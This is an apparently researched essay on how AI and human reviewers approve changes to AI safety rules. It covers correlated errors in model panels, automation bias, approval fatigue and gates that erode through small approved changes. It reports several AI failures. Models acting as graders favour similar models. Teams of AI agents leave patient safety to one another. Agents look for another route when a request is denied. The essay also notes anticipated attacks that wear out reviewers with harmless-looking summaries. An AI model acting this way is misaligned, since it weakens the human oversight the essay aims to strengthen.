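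A panel can be more accurate than its average reviewer and still less accurate than its best one. Suppose three reviewers are right 60%, 70% and 85% of the time, an average of about 72%. Even if their errors are independent, a majority vote is right only 81% of the time, because the two weaker reviewers sometimes outvote the strongest. Correlated errors usually make the panel less accurate. In Kohli's main dataset, the panel beat its average member by about 4.5 percentage points but was barely more accurate than its best member.

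The right comparison depends on whether the company knows which reviewer is best. Kohli needed the correct answers to find out, and the best model was Alibaba's Qwen3-32B on MNLI but Claude Sonnet 4.5 on SNLI. For changes to safety rules, the correct answers may not be known for months, or ever. In that case, a panel reduces the risk of relying on a bad reviewer, which is a reasonable reason to use one. A company that knows the outcomes of a few hundred past decisions would do better to test each model on them first.

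A panel also doesn't need nine models to provide this protection. Five of Kohli's nine models provided about 90% of the effective number of independent votes that all nine did. For six of the nine, removing just that model made the majority vote more accurate. Dropping Gemini 2.5 Pro, whose errors closely matched those of Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-4o, raised accuracy by 1.3 percentage points.

### Different developers, similar mistakes

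In Kohli's panel, choosing reviewers from different developers barely made their errors less alike. Pairs of models from the same developer had an average correlation of about 0.44, compared with 0.39 for pairs from different developers, and the three most correlated pairs were all from different developers. A panel made up of the best model from each family had an effective number of 1.93, lower than that of the full panel of nine.

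Gorbett and colleagues looked at this in more detail with 15 open-weight models, which anyone can download, from five families. The models judged whether claims in five datasets were true or false. The researchers recorded the models' text answers and also trained probes, simple classifiers that predict from a model's internal activity whether a claim is true. With one kind of probe, pairing models from different families cut the average error correlation from 0.36 to 0.26, but the share of false claims that both models accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With another kind of probe, the correlation fell from 0.42 to 0.35, but the share that both accepted rose slightly, from 8.4% to 8.9%.

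Joint acceptance barely changed because the correlation accounts for only about half of it. The rest is chance overlap, which a second reviewer from another family does not reduce unless it is also more accurate. Gorbett and colleagues estimate the benefit of the lower correlation at about one percentage point. Joint acceptance by individual pairs, by contrast, ranged from 0.5% to 29%. A company would therefore learn much more by testing the pair it plans to use than by checking who made the models.

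These figures come from probes, and few companies would let a probe approve a policy change. The text answers had a simpler problem in that the models answered yes too readily. Pairs of models jointly accepted 30% of false claims at their normal settings. When the researchers adjusted the cutoff to make yes as common in the text answers as in the probe results, the figure fell to 13%. An AI reviewer with the same tendency would approve too many changes, but a company could correct much of this by requiring more confidence before counting an answer as approval.

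Larger surveys also show similar mistakes across developers. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared models on two public leaderboards of multiple-choice questions. On one, with 71 models, two models that were both wrong chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% expected from random guessing among the wrong answers. On the other, with 349 models, they did so 42% of the time, compared with 13% expected from guessing. Models that shared a developer or an underlying design were more likely to agree on errors. More accurate models were too, even after the researchers allowed for these connections. A Google model and one from the company Writer gave the same answer to 99.9% of the questions they both got wrong, although the researchers knew of no publicly stated relationship between the two.

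*Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025) found the same trend with a measure that adjusts for the agreement expected from accuracy alone. It also found that models acting as graders favor models that resemble them. For example, a large Qwen model marked 71% of a smaller Qwen model's answers correct but only 67% of a Llama model's, although the Llama model scored higher on multiple-choice versions of the questions (51% versus 41%). This kind of favoritism persisted after the researchers controlled for accuracy, so a company that has a model draft its proposals should be careful about having a similar model review them.

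Better models can make a better panel even if their errors become more correlated. In the earlier example, two reviewers with error rates of 20% and a correlation of 0.4 jointly approved 10.4% of harmful changes. If better models bring the individual rate down to 10% but the correlation rises to 0.6, they jointly approve 6.4%. This improvement comes entirely from the lower individual error rate, since the second reviewer now catches 36% of the first one's wrong approvals, down from 48%.

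Most of the models in these studies are now old. Rao and Callison-Burch (2026) tested newer ones in *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*, which covers grading written work against lists of criteria. They compared three fast language models (GPT-5.6 Luna, Gemini 3.8 Flash and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash) with two "decision models", which return probabilities over a fixed set of answers and write no text. Because the two kinds of reviewer work so differently, they might fail on different cases.

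The models mostly failed on the same cases. The researchers collected 84 of the most confident mistakes made by Jev, one of the two decision models, and found that the language models repeated its wrong answer 96% of the time. If the errors had been independent, the figure would have been about 50%. For the other decision model, the figures were 86% and 48%. Replacing the fast language models with their developers' more expensive ones changed little, and pooling the verdicts did not demonstrably beat the best single reviewer in any setup.

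Some of these mistakes may be defensible. On the tests with several human raters, 62 of Jev's 72 most confident errors were on cases where the raters disagreed. Still, the result complicates an obvious way to save money, which is to let a cheap reviewer decide the cases where its confidence is high and send the rest to a better one. Rao and Callison-Burch simulated this and found that it often cut costs by more than half. With the fast language models as the second stage, it improved accuracy by at most 2.7 points over the best single reviewer, even with ideally chosen cutoffs.

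### Finding shared mistakes without an answer key

A company can measure error correlation directly only if it knows which approvals were mistakes, and usually it doesn't. Gorbett and colleagues propose a partial solution. They pair each claim with its opposite, so that exactly one of the two is true, and ask the reviewer about each separately. For example, one pair consists of the claims that sixty-one is smaller than seventy-two and that it is larger. A reviewer that accepts both claims must be wrong about one of them, which is clear without doing the arithmetic. If two reviewers each accept both claims, they have made the same mistake.

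The share of pairs in which both reviewers accept both statements is a lower bound on how often they jointly accept false claims. Suppose they judge 100 pairs and both accept the false statement in 10 of them, a joint acceptance rate of 10%. In 6 of those pairs, both also accept the true statement, so the check exposes the contradiction. In the other 4, at least one reviewer rejects the true statement, so the check misses the error. The check therefore shows that the rate is at least 6%.

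For the invented threshold change, one statement could be that the separate filter on the model's answers catches at least 95% of the dangerous requests that would newly get through, and the other that it catches fewer than 95%. The guarantee fails if both statements can be true. "The new threshold is acceptable" and "the old threshold is acceptable" would not work, because a sensible reviewer could agree with both.

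The check misses consistent mistakes. If both reviewers believe that the filter catches 95% when it really catches 60%, they will accept the first statement, reject the second and look exactly like two reviewers who are right. How often this happens depends on the reviewer. For the text answers, the check exposed 71% to 98% of joint errors, depending on the dataset, partly because the models answered yes too often. After the researchers corrected for this, the range was 30% to 78%. For the probes, it was 5% to 77%.

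Gorbett and colleagues prove that unlabeled verdicts cannot raise this minimum without further assumptions about which statements are true. Finding no contradictions is therefore weak evidence that two reviewers rarely err together. The evidence is even weaker for models trained to answer consistently, since that training can remove contradictions without correcting the mistakes.

A company with access to a model's internal activity can also check the approvals the reviewers were least certain about. The researchers ranked the claims that both probes accepted by how close either probe had come to rejecting them. In the tenth closest to rejection, 23% of claims were false, compared with 10% of all jointly accepted claims. Ranking the claims with a more accurate probe was a better way to find the false ones than looking for patterns in how the two models behaved together.

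### Judging safety proposals

Approving a change to a safety rule differs greatly from labeling sentences or grading essays. The proposer usually chooses much of the evidence, the harm may be rare, and reasonable people can disagree about whether a gain justifies a risk. Error correlations measured on simpler tasks are a reason to expect AI reviewers' errors to overlap here too, but a company can't determine from them how much.

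*TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, August 2026) is a more relevant benchmark that tests whether models can tell which of two AI safety research proposals experienced researchers prefer. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote the proposals, and ten safety researchers with six months to four years of experience scored them from 1 to 5. The researchers first worked alone, then discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores. The final benchmark has 92 pairs of proposals with a clear preference, meaning that after the discussion one researcher was strongly confident in both scores and the scores differed by at least two points.

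The best model, Claude Fable 5, agreed with the researchers' preference 60% of the time. The other models were statistically indistinguishable from guessing. Researchers who had not taken part in the same discussion agreed with that preference an estimated 77% of the time. With only 92 pairs, the margin of error on the 60% is about ten points either way, so the size of the gap between Fable 5 and these researchers is uncertain.

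A panel would not easily make up for such weak reviewers. If nine models were each right 60% of the time and their errors were fully independent, their majority vote would be right 73% of the time, still less often than the experts. With the equivalent of only about two independent reviewers, the panel would gain very little accuracy.

Baig and colleagues also looked at why the models failed, and two of the reasons would matter for approvals. Swapping the order of two proposals changed a model's stated probability by up to 25 percentage points. The models also gave too much weight to how well a proposal answered the question that had prompted it, despite instructions not to. On the 18 pairs of proposals that shared a question, removing it improved accuracy by 17 points. A reviewer of safety rules with the same weakness might approve a higher threshold because it solves the product team's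 complaint about refusals, without giving enough thought to what else it lets through.

The human results are not entirely reassuring either. Before discussion, a researcher's preference between two proposals for the same question matched those of the other pair of researchers only 53% of the time. Discussion alone did not raise agreement, which was 49% overall afterwards. Agreement reached 68% only among judgments that researchers still held with strong confidence after discussion. An approval panel could therefore ask each reviewer how confident they are and treat a hesitant approval as a request for more evidence.

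Both the people and the models may have had too little time. A reader of the *TASTE* announcement on the forum LessWrong calculated that the researchers spent about ten minutes on each proposal, including discussion, and pointed out that Fable 5 used few words of reasoning and could not search the web. Fable 5's score rose from 48% at its lowest reasoning setting to 60% at its highest, but higher settings did not reliably help the other models. The benchmark measures agreement with researchers' preferences, and nobody has carried out the proposed research to see whose preferences were right.

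*Forged Peer Judgments Mislead Multimodal LLM Judge Panels* (Shu, 2026) found that seeing another reviewer's statement can sway AI reviewers, which is one more reason to collect their verdicts separately.

### When nobody owns the whole

Reviewers can also fail because each leaves the important question to someone else. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) studied this in teams of AI agents, some of which had to get a reviewer's approval for their work. In the main experiment, the agents built a program to decide which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The program had to catch at least 95% of cases while keeping the average cost below $1,000 per patient. The researchers chose targets that could not both be met, so that they could tell from the finished program which goal the agents had favored.

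A single agent tended to favor the patients, but a team of one project manager and eight coders often did not. With Claude Mythos Preview, the most capable model in the experiment, the share of sepsis cases caught by the team's program was 59 percentage points lower than the share caught by the single agent's. The difference was about 35 points with Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.6, and 5 points or less with two less capable models. More capable models did not always have larger gaps, however. On a second task, recommending news articles without spreading misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap of all.

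The researchers then required each coder to submit its part of the program to a reviewer and revise it until the reviewer accepted it. They tried a dedicated reviewer for each coder, coders reviewing one another, and the project manager reviewing everyone, each with and without instructions to consider the safety of the whole system. None of the six arrangements reliably closed the gap with the single agent.

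Srinivasan and colleagues attribute much of the problem to diffusion of responsibility, the tendency of group members to leave a problem to someone else. An AI model read the transcripts and recorded what the agents did. Compared with single agents, teams were less likely to test the finished program on real data, notice that it missed sick patients, or fix the problem once they noticed it. On the sepsis task, these three behaviors statistically accounted for 84% of the difference between teams and single agents. The link was weaker on the news task.

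Making one agent responsible for safety worked much better. The project manager named one of the coders as safety lead, responsible for the whole program and allowed to change any part of it. Across the five models, the share of sepsis cases caught was about 26 percentage points higher than with the ordinary team. When the manager also wrote a safety specification, the gain over the ordinary team was 32 points, and this combination was the most reliable arrangement on both programming tasks. Telling every coder that it was personally responsible for safety did not reliably work.

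The experiment has important limits as a guide to approving safety rules. The reviewers were approving pieces of a program, all the models were from Anthropic's Claude family, and every agent in a team ran on the same model. The reviewers may therefore have shared the blind spots of the coders they were checking, and a team of different models might do better.

But the same failure could easily occur in an approval panel. For the threshold change, a lawyer might check that the new wording complies with the company's published policy, an engineer might check that the classifier runs correctly at 0.60, and a product manager might check that complaints would fall. All three could approve in good faith even if no one had run the known harmful requests at both settings. Adding a fourth approver would not fix this unless they were responsible for checking the overall effect and had the authority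 to stop the change.

A single safety lead can also be wrong, so letting the other reviewers keep their vetoes would be sensible. Srinivasan and colleagues did not test a safety lead together with reviewer approval, so it is unclear whether the lead would stay as diligent knowing that several others also had to sign off.

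## Human sign-off

Many approval processes end with a person signing off before a change takes effect. One reason is that people know things a proposal leaves out. The safety engineer in the threshold example might remember that the separate filter on the model's answers broke down last month. A company can also hold a person accountable for a decision, and someone with enough authority can stop a change that everyone else wants.

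A signature brings these benefits only if the person had enough time, could see the evidence, knew how to judge it and was free to refuse. Time and competence both seemed to matter in *Looks Fine to Me*, an experiment by Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026). They asked 36 people each to write six short Python functions with a coding agent. For two of the functions, the agent's code contained a planted defect that the supplied checks did not catch. The instructions warned everyone that passing the checks did not guarantee correct code.

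Participants fixed 28 of the 71 planted defects for which the researchers had results. They spent an average of 10.8 minutes on the tasks where they succeeded and 5.8 minutes on those where they failed, although some of the extra time presumably went into the repair. Beginners fixed 17% of the defects, intermediate programmers 39% and advanced programmers 57%. These figures are rough because there were only six beginners and seven advanced programmers. Experience with AI agents made no detectable difference.

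When participants missed a defect, they still rated their confidence in the code at 4 or 5 out of 5 in 79% of cases. Their ratings of how thoroughly they had checked were more informative, at least when compared with the same person's ratings on other tasks. A company that asks reviewers how confident they are should also ask what they checked.

People who approve the actions of AI agents often lack the evidence to judge them. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analyzed 290 reports of agents mishandling users' files. In 31 of them, the approval prompt showed a command but not what it would do to the files. For example, a request to run a setup script looks routine, but approving it authorizes whatever code the script contains. A proposal to move a threshold from 0.50 to 0.60 is just as uninformative without a sample of the requests that would newly pass.

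Reviewers' freedom to refuse depends partly on how much they rely on their employer's goodwill. A refusal also has to prevent the refused action. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of how software practitioners make permission decisions, notes that agents are designed to look for another route when someone denies a request. The reviewer may then get a second request that would have much the same effect but looks less alarming.

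### Second checks in hospitals

For decades, children's hospitals have required two nurses to check many medicines, so they offer some of the best evidence on what a second signature achieves. In an independent double-check, the second nurse compares the prepared dose with the original order without any cues from the first nurse. In a primed double-check, the first nurse shares information that may influence the second, for example by reading the dose aloud and asking for confirmation.

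In *Associations between double-checking and medication administration errors* (Westbrook et al., 2021), observers followed 298 nurses in a children's hospital as they gave 5,140 doses. A reviewer who did not know how the nurses had checked each dose then compared the observations with patients' records to find errors. Hospital policy required a double-check for 3,563 of the doses. Nurses nearly always did one, but the check was primed for 92.5% of these doses and independent for only 1.0% (36 doses).

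Among doses for which policy required a double-check, double-checking had no significant association with errors. The odds of an error were 11% lower with a double-check, but the 95% confidence interval ran from 35% lower to 21% higher. Only 231 of these doses lacked a complete double-check, which left a small comparison group. The result is a reason to doubt primed checks, but it provides almost no evidence about independent ones because the nurses so rarely did them.

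Optional double-checks were associated with better results. Policy let nurses decide whether to double-check 1,577 doses, and they checked 416. The odds of an error were 29% lower for the double-checked doses, and the errors were potentially less severe. Perhaps nurses pay more attention to a check they have asked for, or the nurses who ask for one are more careful anyway. An observational study can't separate these explanations.

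*Effectiveness of double checking to reduce medication administration errors* (Koyama et al., 2020) reviewed 13 studies and found too little evidence to say whether double-checking reduces errors. Of the three good-quality studies, one found a significant reduction, one found no association, and the third reported only how often staff followed the policy. None of the 13 measured harm to patients. Only three reported whether and how they had distinguished independent checks from primed ones, so the literature mostly does not test independent checks, the kind that ought to work.

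The checks also take a lot of time, an average of 6.4 minutes each in the children's hospital. *Oncology nurses' beliefs and attitudes towards the double-check of chemotherapy medications* cites an older comparison that found 2.12 errors per 1,000 medicines with double-checking and 2.98 with single-checking. If checks in that study took as long as those in the children's hospital, which is a big assumption, preventing each error would have taken more than 120 hours of checking. That much checking might be well justified for a lethal drug, but not for a vitamin.

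### Two readers for one mammogram

Breast screening is a better test of independence, because many programs have two experts read every mammogram and some hide the first expert's verdict from the second. An expert who suspects cancer recalls the woman for more tests, which is equivalent to a reviewer objecting to a change.

A second reader who doesn't know the first reader's result finds more cancers. Coolen, Voogd and colleagues studied 99,013 mammograms in *Impact of the second reader on screening outcome at blinded double reading* (2018). The first readers recalled 2,928 women and found 616 cancers. The second readers recalled another 612 women, of whom 82 had cancer. The second reading found 13% more cancers with 21% more recalls, a much clearer benefit than any from the medication checks.

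Cooper, Jenkinson and colleagues (2021), in *Optimising breast cancer screening reading*, compared blinded and unblinded second readers using data on 1,119,191 women in England, where a third reader or a group settles disagreements. When the first reader recalled a woman attending her first screening, a second reader who could see this verdict agreed 74.7% of the time, compared with 69.8% for a blinded second reader. After disagreements were settled, 22.1% of recalled women had cancer when the second reader was blinded, compared with 20.6% when unblinded. Both methods found about the same number of cancers.

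Blinding may not have caused all of this difference. First readers, who have no earlier verdict to see, also recalled slightly fewer women when the second reader was blinded, so the screening centers probably differed in other ways. However, blinding was also linked to fewer recalls within six centers that used both methods.

The English readers seemed to copy objections but not approvals. When the first reader saw nothing wrong, the second recalled about 2.3% of women whether blinded or not. Copying approvals would be more dangerous for safety rules, and an earlier Dutch study that Cooper and colleagues discuss is more worrying on that point. The Dutch screening program recalled every woman the readers disagreed about, so either reader could in effect veto an all-clear. Blinded pairs caught 83% of cancers and unblinded pairs 76%. The blinded pairs also raised more false alarms, which is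 usual when either reader has a veto.

Warren, Venton and colleagues (2026), in *Impact of using artificial intelligence as a second reader in breast screening*, tested AI as a replacement for some of this human reading. They took past mammograms from two London centers and replaced the second reader's verdict with that of a Google system. Pairs of human readers then settled the disagreements. Accuracy was no worse than with two human readers. People did half as many first and second readings but had to settle 53% more cases, because the AI system and the first reader disagreed more often than two people did. Allowing for this, the researchers estimated that reading time would fall by about 40%.

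The readers who settled disagreements could stop the AI system's recalls, with mixed results. They cleared thousands of healthy women whom the system or the first reader would have recalled. They also overruled the system on 93 women who had cancer or developed it by about the next screening. The readers had some excuse, because in 36 of the 84 cases the researchers could check, the system had marked the wrong place on the image. Information from outside the system did not always help. About 70 of the 93 women had earlier mammograms on file, and in about two-thirds of those cases the readers said the earlier images had changed their decision.

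Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026), in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity*, tested a different division of labor in a Swedish trial of about 106,000 women. They randomly assigned each woman either to standard double reading or to a system in which AI determined whether one or two radiologists would read her scan and helped them spot suspicious areas. Sensitivity, the share of cancers that screening caught, was 80.5% with AI and 73.8% without it, with the same rate of false alarms. Cancers appeared between screenings in 1.55 per 1,000 women in the AI group and 1.76 per 1,000 in the other group, a difference that could be due to chance.

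These results show that a second human reader isn't always necessary when a good tool is available. Researchers can test the tool on thousands of scans with known outcomes, but nobody has a comparable collection of safety-rule changes. A company that replaces a human reviewer with a model would therefore know much less about what it was giving up.

### When the AI recommendation comes first

Automation bias is the tendency to rely too much on an automated recommendation and discount evidence against it. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), a study of the bias in pathology, describes measuring it by counting how often a wrong recommendation makes people abandon an initially correct judgment. Suppose a reviewer rejects 80 harmful changes, then sees a mistaken AI approval for 20 of them and switches to approval on 5. The rate is 5 out of 20, or 25%. A company can calculate this only if the reviewer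 records a verdict before seeing the AI's.

The bias comes partly from the effort of correcting the AI. *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes a randomized experiment in which 2,784 people checked AI-suggested labels. They were less likely to correct a wrong label when doing so took extra work, or when they viewed AI more favorably. Approval forms often create the same problem by requiring a page of explanation to reject a change but only one click to approve it. Requiring a written reason for either decision would at least remove that difference. Time pressure can also make people stick more closely to the first suggestion they see, according to research cited in *Bias in the Loop* (2025).

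An AI review can also do harm by steering the reader's attention. *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?* (2026) cites a controlled study in which expert developers checked code with AI-written reviews. The reviews changed where the developers looked. The developers found more minor problems but no additional severe ones, and they did not save time or become more confident. A safety engineer reading an AI summary of a proposed change could easily focus on the issues it lists and miss others.

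It is less clear how strongly automation bias affects experts doing their own jobs. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counted nine studies that found automation bias and four that did not. The four that did not all used experts on realistic tasks, while many of the other nine used paid online workers with no stake in the answer. The studies that did find the bias among experts doing realistic work found much weaker evidence for it. Conscientious reviewers of safety rules may therefore be less susceptible than the headline results suggest, if they have enough time to review carefully.

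People can also trust AI too little. Iannone, Camporese and colleagues (2026), in *Human Reviewers' Attitudes Toward LLM-generated Security Patches*, asked 111 master's students and 14 professionals to choose between two fixes for each of four real security flaws. After each choice, the researchers falsely told them that a person had written one of the fixes, when AI models had written both. Most participants ignored the information, but some switched to the supposedly human fix, and a few admitted that its author was the reason. Hiding the proposer's identity during the first review would guard against both too little and too much trust in AI, with little downside. Reviewers may still need to know the proposer's identity later, since a change that an AI system proposes to its own rules deserves extra suspicion.

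### Approval fatigue

People who have approved many harmless requests may stop reading new ones, a problem called approval fatigue. Coding agents cause a lot of it because they ask permission to run commands or edit files many times a day. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users of its coding agent approve 97% of these prompts. Those users aren't necessarily careless, since most of the commands are probably safe.

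The company paid 1,053 professional testers to do coding work in an artificial environment to see how they would respond to an unsafe command. Partway through each session, one prompt displayed a clearly dangerous command, which the testers rejected 13.6% of the time. They rejected about 17% of such commands early in a session, but only about 5% after 50 or more prompts. A classifier that automatically reviews each command blocked 89% of the same commands, regardless of session length.

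The published totals are enough to work out how the two kinds of reviewer overlapped:

| | Automated check blocked it | Automated check allowed it |
|---|---|---|
| Tester rejected it | 137 | 6 |
| Tester approved it | 800 | 110 |

If either reviewer could veto a command, the pair would have stopped 943 of the 1,053, or 89.6%. The human veto therefore added only about half a percentage point to the automated check's rate. The testers caught 6 of the 116 commands that the check missed; if their errors had been independent of the check's, they would have caught about 16. The error correlation is only about 0.09 by the earlier formula, but a low correlation helps little when the testers missed nearly everything.

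The testers had no real project to protect, and Anthropic was arguing for its own product. But the company also found that users reject 39% of the plans its agent presents for approval, compared with 3% of individual permission requests. Some of those rejections surely reflect taste rather than danger. Even so, people evidently do push back when requests are less frequent and describe something they care about. A reviewer who sees three proposed rule changes a month is in a much better position than a tester on the fiftieth prompt of the day. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production systems.

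Fatigue can also lead people to remove the gate. According to Anthropic, 62% of users have turned off permission checks or told the agent to stop asking about shell commands, and a quarter of interactive sessions start with the checks off. In *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files*, automatic approval played a part in 80 of the 290 reports. Turning off approval requests is gate erosion on a small scale, because the user approves a change that removes later approvals.

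Reviewing code carefully does not seem to stop developers from approving agents' actions carelessly. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents. Of those who carefully reviewed most or all of their agents' code, 61% still often approved at least one type of action, such as running destructive commands or reading secret files, without looking closely. Among the other developers, the figure was 67%, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

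Of the developers who were aware of security or privacy problems involving agents, 70% often approved actions without close review, compared with 43% of the rest. The gap remained after the researchers adjusted for how much people used agents, which could have explained it if heavy users both hear about more incidents and approve more casually. Developers of safety-critical systems also reported more unexamined approvals than other developers. These findings are self-reported, so the exact percentages may be off, but they give little reason to expect that a training course on AI incidents would do much to improve review.

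*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* notes that Google DeepMind researchers anticipate attacks that deliberately wear reviewers out or show them harmless-looking summaries of harmful actions.

### When others also check

Human reviewers may also leave a problem to one another, as the teams of AI agents in the previous section did. The best-known argument that this can make a whole system less safe concerns nuclear guards. After the attacks of September 11, 2001, officials rushed to add security forces at American nuclear facilities. Sagan (2004), in *The Problem of Redundancy Problem*, argued that more guards could mean less security, for three reasons:

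- **Common-mode error.** An addition meant as a backup can create a way for everything to fail at once. Each new guard, for instance, might be a traitor with inside access. If the chance is 1% per guard and one traitor is enough, ten guards bring a nearly 10% chance of disaster.
- **Social shirking.** Guards make less effort because they assume that others will deal with the problem.
- **Overcompensation.** People who feel better protected take bigger risks.

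The first reason applies only partly to approval panels. If every reviewer must approve, a corrupt reviewer can't pass a harmful change alone. But every new reviewer of a biology filter may learn which dangerous requests get past it, so a bigger panel is more likely to leak that information.

Shirking is a more obvious danger, and the earlier arithmetic shows how much of it a panel can tolerate. Suppose one careful reviewer wrongly approves 20% of harmful changes, and a company adds a second whose errors have a correlation of 0.4 with the first's. If both relax because someone else is checking, and each reviewer's error rate rises to one in three, the pair also approves 20% of harmful changes, so the second reviewer adds no protection. With independent errors, each rate would have to rise to about 45% to cancel out the benefit.

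Overcompensation could have a similar effect. Two reviewers with the original error rates approve about half as many harmful changes as one does. If proposers trust the panel to catch mistakes and so submit twice as many harmful changes, about as many are approved as with one reviewer.

Sagan's argument drew several replies. Bunn (2004), in *Thinking about How Many Guards Will Do the Job*, agreed that it is wrong to treat guards as spare parts that don't affect each other's performance, and noted that the problem arises wherever an organization decides how many people to assign to a safety-critical task. Apostolakis (2004), in *Redundancy and nuclear security*, replied that redundancy as Sagan discussed it has little relevance to nuclear security, and preferred an approach based on risk assessment. Ghaffarzadegan (2008), in *How a System Backfires*, simulated adding guards to a generic security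 system, and the results supported two of the three hypotheses, including common-mode error. Such a simulation can show that the mechanisms are coherent, but not how strong they are in real organizations.

There is little direct evidence that human reviewers slacken enough to cancel out the benefit of a second check. The mammogram results are evidence against this, since second readers found many additional cancers even though everyone knew each scan would be read twice. The medication results are at least consistent with shirking. Sagan's argument is best taken as a reason to measure what each additional reviewer contributes, and it doesn't justify going back to one reviewer.

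### Making sign-off more reliable

The easiest improvement is to have each reviewer write down a verdict, with reasons, before seeing anyone else's. The breast-screening comparisons support this fairly well, despite their confounding, and a written first verdict also makes it possible to measure automation bias. AI reviewers can fit into the same arrangement. In *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening*, a German study by Lehnen, Polenske and colleagues (2026), two people read each mammogram and an AI system analyzed it independently. A conference then discussed every scan that a reader considered suspicious or to which the AI system gave its highest risk score, so the system could add scans to the discussion but couldn't remove any that a reader had flagged.

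Blind verdicts do not help when all the reviewers see the same misleading evidence. *Nurses' Adherence to Double-Checking* recommends that the second nurse check a dose against the original order before looking at the colleague's check. Giving the safety engineer a separate sample, as suggested earlier for the threshold change, follows the same principle. There is little direct evidence on how much this helps. It also takes longer, which makes people more likely to skip it. In *Opioid Room of Horrors*, a hospital simulation with planted hazards, participants caught or avoided a median of six out of eight hazards but completed a median of only one of the seven steps in the double-check.

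Naming one person as responsible for the overall effect of a change would address shirking. The strongest evidence comes from the AI teams in the previous section, where a safety lead improved results much more than extra reviewers did. The evidence for people is indirect. The *International AI Safety Report* says automation bias appears to vary with accountability, and the nurses who chose to double-check did better than those who were required to.

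Reducing the number of requests gives reviewers more time for each. A safety engineer with five hours a week can spend 6 minutes on each of 50 requests or 30 minutes on each of 10. Participants in the coding experiment needed nearly 11 minutes to find and fix a defect in one short function, so 6 minutes is probably too little for a rule change. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) compares two imaginary guards for the same agent, one that refers five actions a day to a person and one that refers 500. It argues that the second provides more oversight but has the worse outcome, because people stop paying attention.

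Somebody then has to decide which requests can skip human review. *Let the Agent Do It?* proposes that approval prompts show whether an action can be undone, and it is reasonable to exempt reversible changes first. But a threshold change is only partly reversible, because restoring the old setting doesn't take back an answer that someone has already read. Bundling many small changes into one large request is a poor way to reduce the number of requests, since more than half of the developers in Wu and colleagues' survey found large changes to AI-written code difficult to review.

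The most direct way to test any approval process is to plant bad changes. The company writes proposals it knows are harmful, mixes them with real ones and counts how many each reviewer catches. Anthropic's experiment shows how to do this safely. It changed only the text of the prompt, so approving the dangerous command didn't run it. A company could similarly ensure that a planted proposal can't take effect even if every reviewer approves it.

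A test of human reviewers is misleading if bad cases are much more common in it than in real life. *Reader bias in breast cancer screening related to cancer prevalence* used 758 mammograms, half of them from women with cancer. Radiologists flagged 64% of the cancers when they originally read these scans among thousands of ordinary ones. Radiologists who read them as a test set flagged 84%, but also wrongly flagged 33% of the healthy women, compared with 4% originally. A company that tests its reviewers on mostly bad proposals would likewise overestimate how many bad ones they catch in their normal work.

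Planted proposals should therefore be rare and unannounced, so evidence accumulates slowly. A panel that reviews 100 real proposals a year, with one planted for every 20 real ones, would take four years to produce 20 results, too few to distinguish independent reviewers from correlated ones. Pooling results across panels would help, though it would hide differences between them.

Feedback from such tests may also improve reviewers. In the coding experiment, participants saw their results halfway through, and the share of defects they fixed rose from 28% in the first round to 51% in the second. Practice could explain some of the increase. However, the effect of seeing a single failure seems to fade quickly. Participants fixed 12 of the 24 planted defects that came immediately after a task in which the agent's code had visibly failed, but only 1 of 11 when one task with correct code came in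 between. These numbers are small, but they suggest that a yearly exercise would do little to keep reviewers alert. More frequent tests might work better, although each planted proposal takes time that reviewers could spend on a real one.

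## Small approved changes that add up

Planted proposals test whether reviewers notice a harmful change. A gate can also weaken through a series of changes, each too small to look harmful.

Suppose the reviewers in the threshold example approve the rise from 0.50 to 0.60. A few months later, the product team asks for 0.65. Nothing terrible has happened, and the people in the new band again seem to be mostly students and nurses. The reviewers run the 100 known harmful requests at both settings and find that two more would get through. They approve the change because they accepted the same increase last time, and then receive three similar proposals.

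| Threshold | Known harmful requests that get through | Increase since the last approval | Increase since 0.50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 3 | – | – |
| 0.60 | 5 | 2 | 2 |
| 0.65 | 7 | 2 | 4 |
| 0.70 | 9 | 2 | 6 |
| 0.75 | 11 | 2 | 8 |
| 0.80 | 13 | 2 | 10 |

The reviewers would probably have refused to go straight from 0.50 to 0.80. But they compare each proposal with the current rule, which they approved last time, so they never see the growth shown in the last column. The later steps even look milder in proportional terms, because the first rise increases the number of misses by two-thirds and the last by less than a fifth.

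Sampling noise makes the problem worse. If the reviewers drew a fresh sample of 100 harmful requests for each setting, the margin of error on each comparison would be at least five percentage points. Each rise of two points would look like chance, although a rise of ten would stand out.

If each rise were worth the risk it added, and the risks simply added up, all five together would be worth it too. Small steps are dangerous when reviewers approve any change below a certain size without weighing it, or when the combined risk is greater than the sum of the separate risks. Suppose the classifier misses 3% of harmful requests and the separate filter on the model's answers misses 10% of those, so 0.3% get past both. Raising only the classifier's miss rate to 13% would increase that to 1.3%. Raising only the filter's miss rate to 30% would increase it to 0.9%. Doing both would increase it to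 3.9%, about twice the 1.9% you would get by adding the separate increases. This could easily happen if each of the two teams justified its own change by pointing to the other team's gate.

Adding reviewers does not help if they all use the current rule as their baseline. They could be independent in every other respect and still approve all five rises.

### The Challenger boosters

The best-known example is the loss of the space shuttle *Challenger*, which broke apart 73 seconds after launch on January 28, 1986, killing all seven people on board. The Rogers Commission, the presidential commission that investigated the accident, traced it to a joint in the right booster rocket, where the seals failed to contain hot gas. Each joint had two rubber O-rings, a primary seal and a backup.

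Neither NASA nor Morton Thiokol, the company that made the boosters, had expected hot gas to touch the rings at all. The Rogers Commission found that when tests and flights showed damage, both organizations responded by increasing the amount they considered acceptable:

- **November 1981.** Gas burned 0.053 inches into a primary ring on the second shuttle flight. The reviews before the next flight did not mention it.
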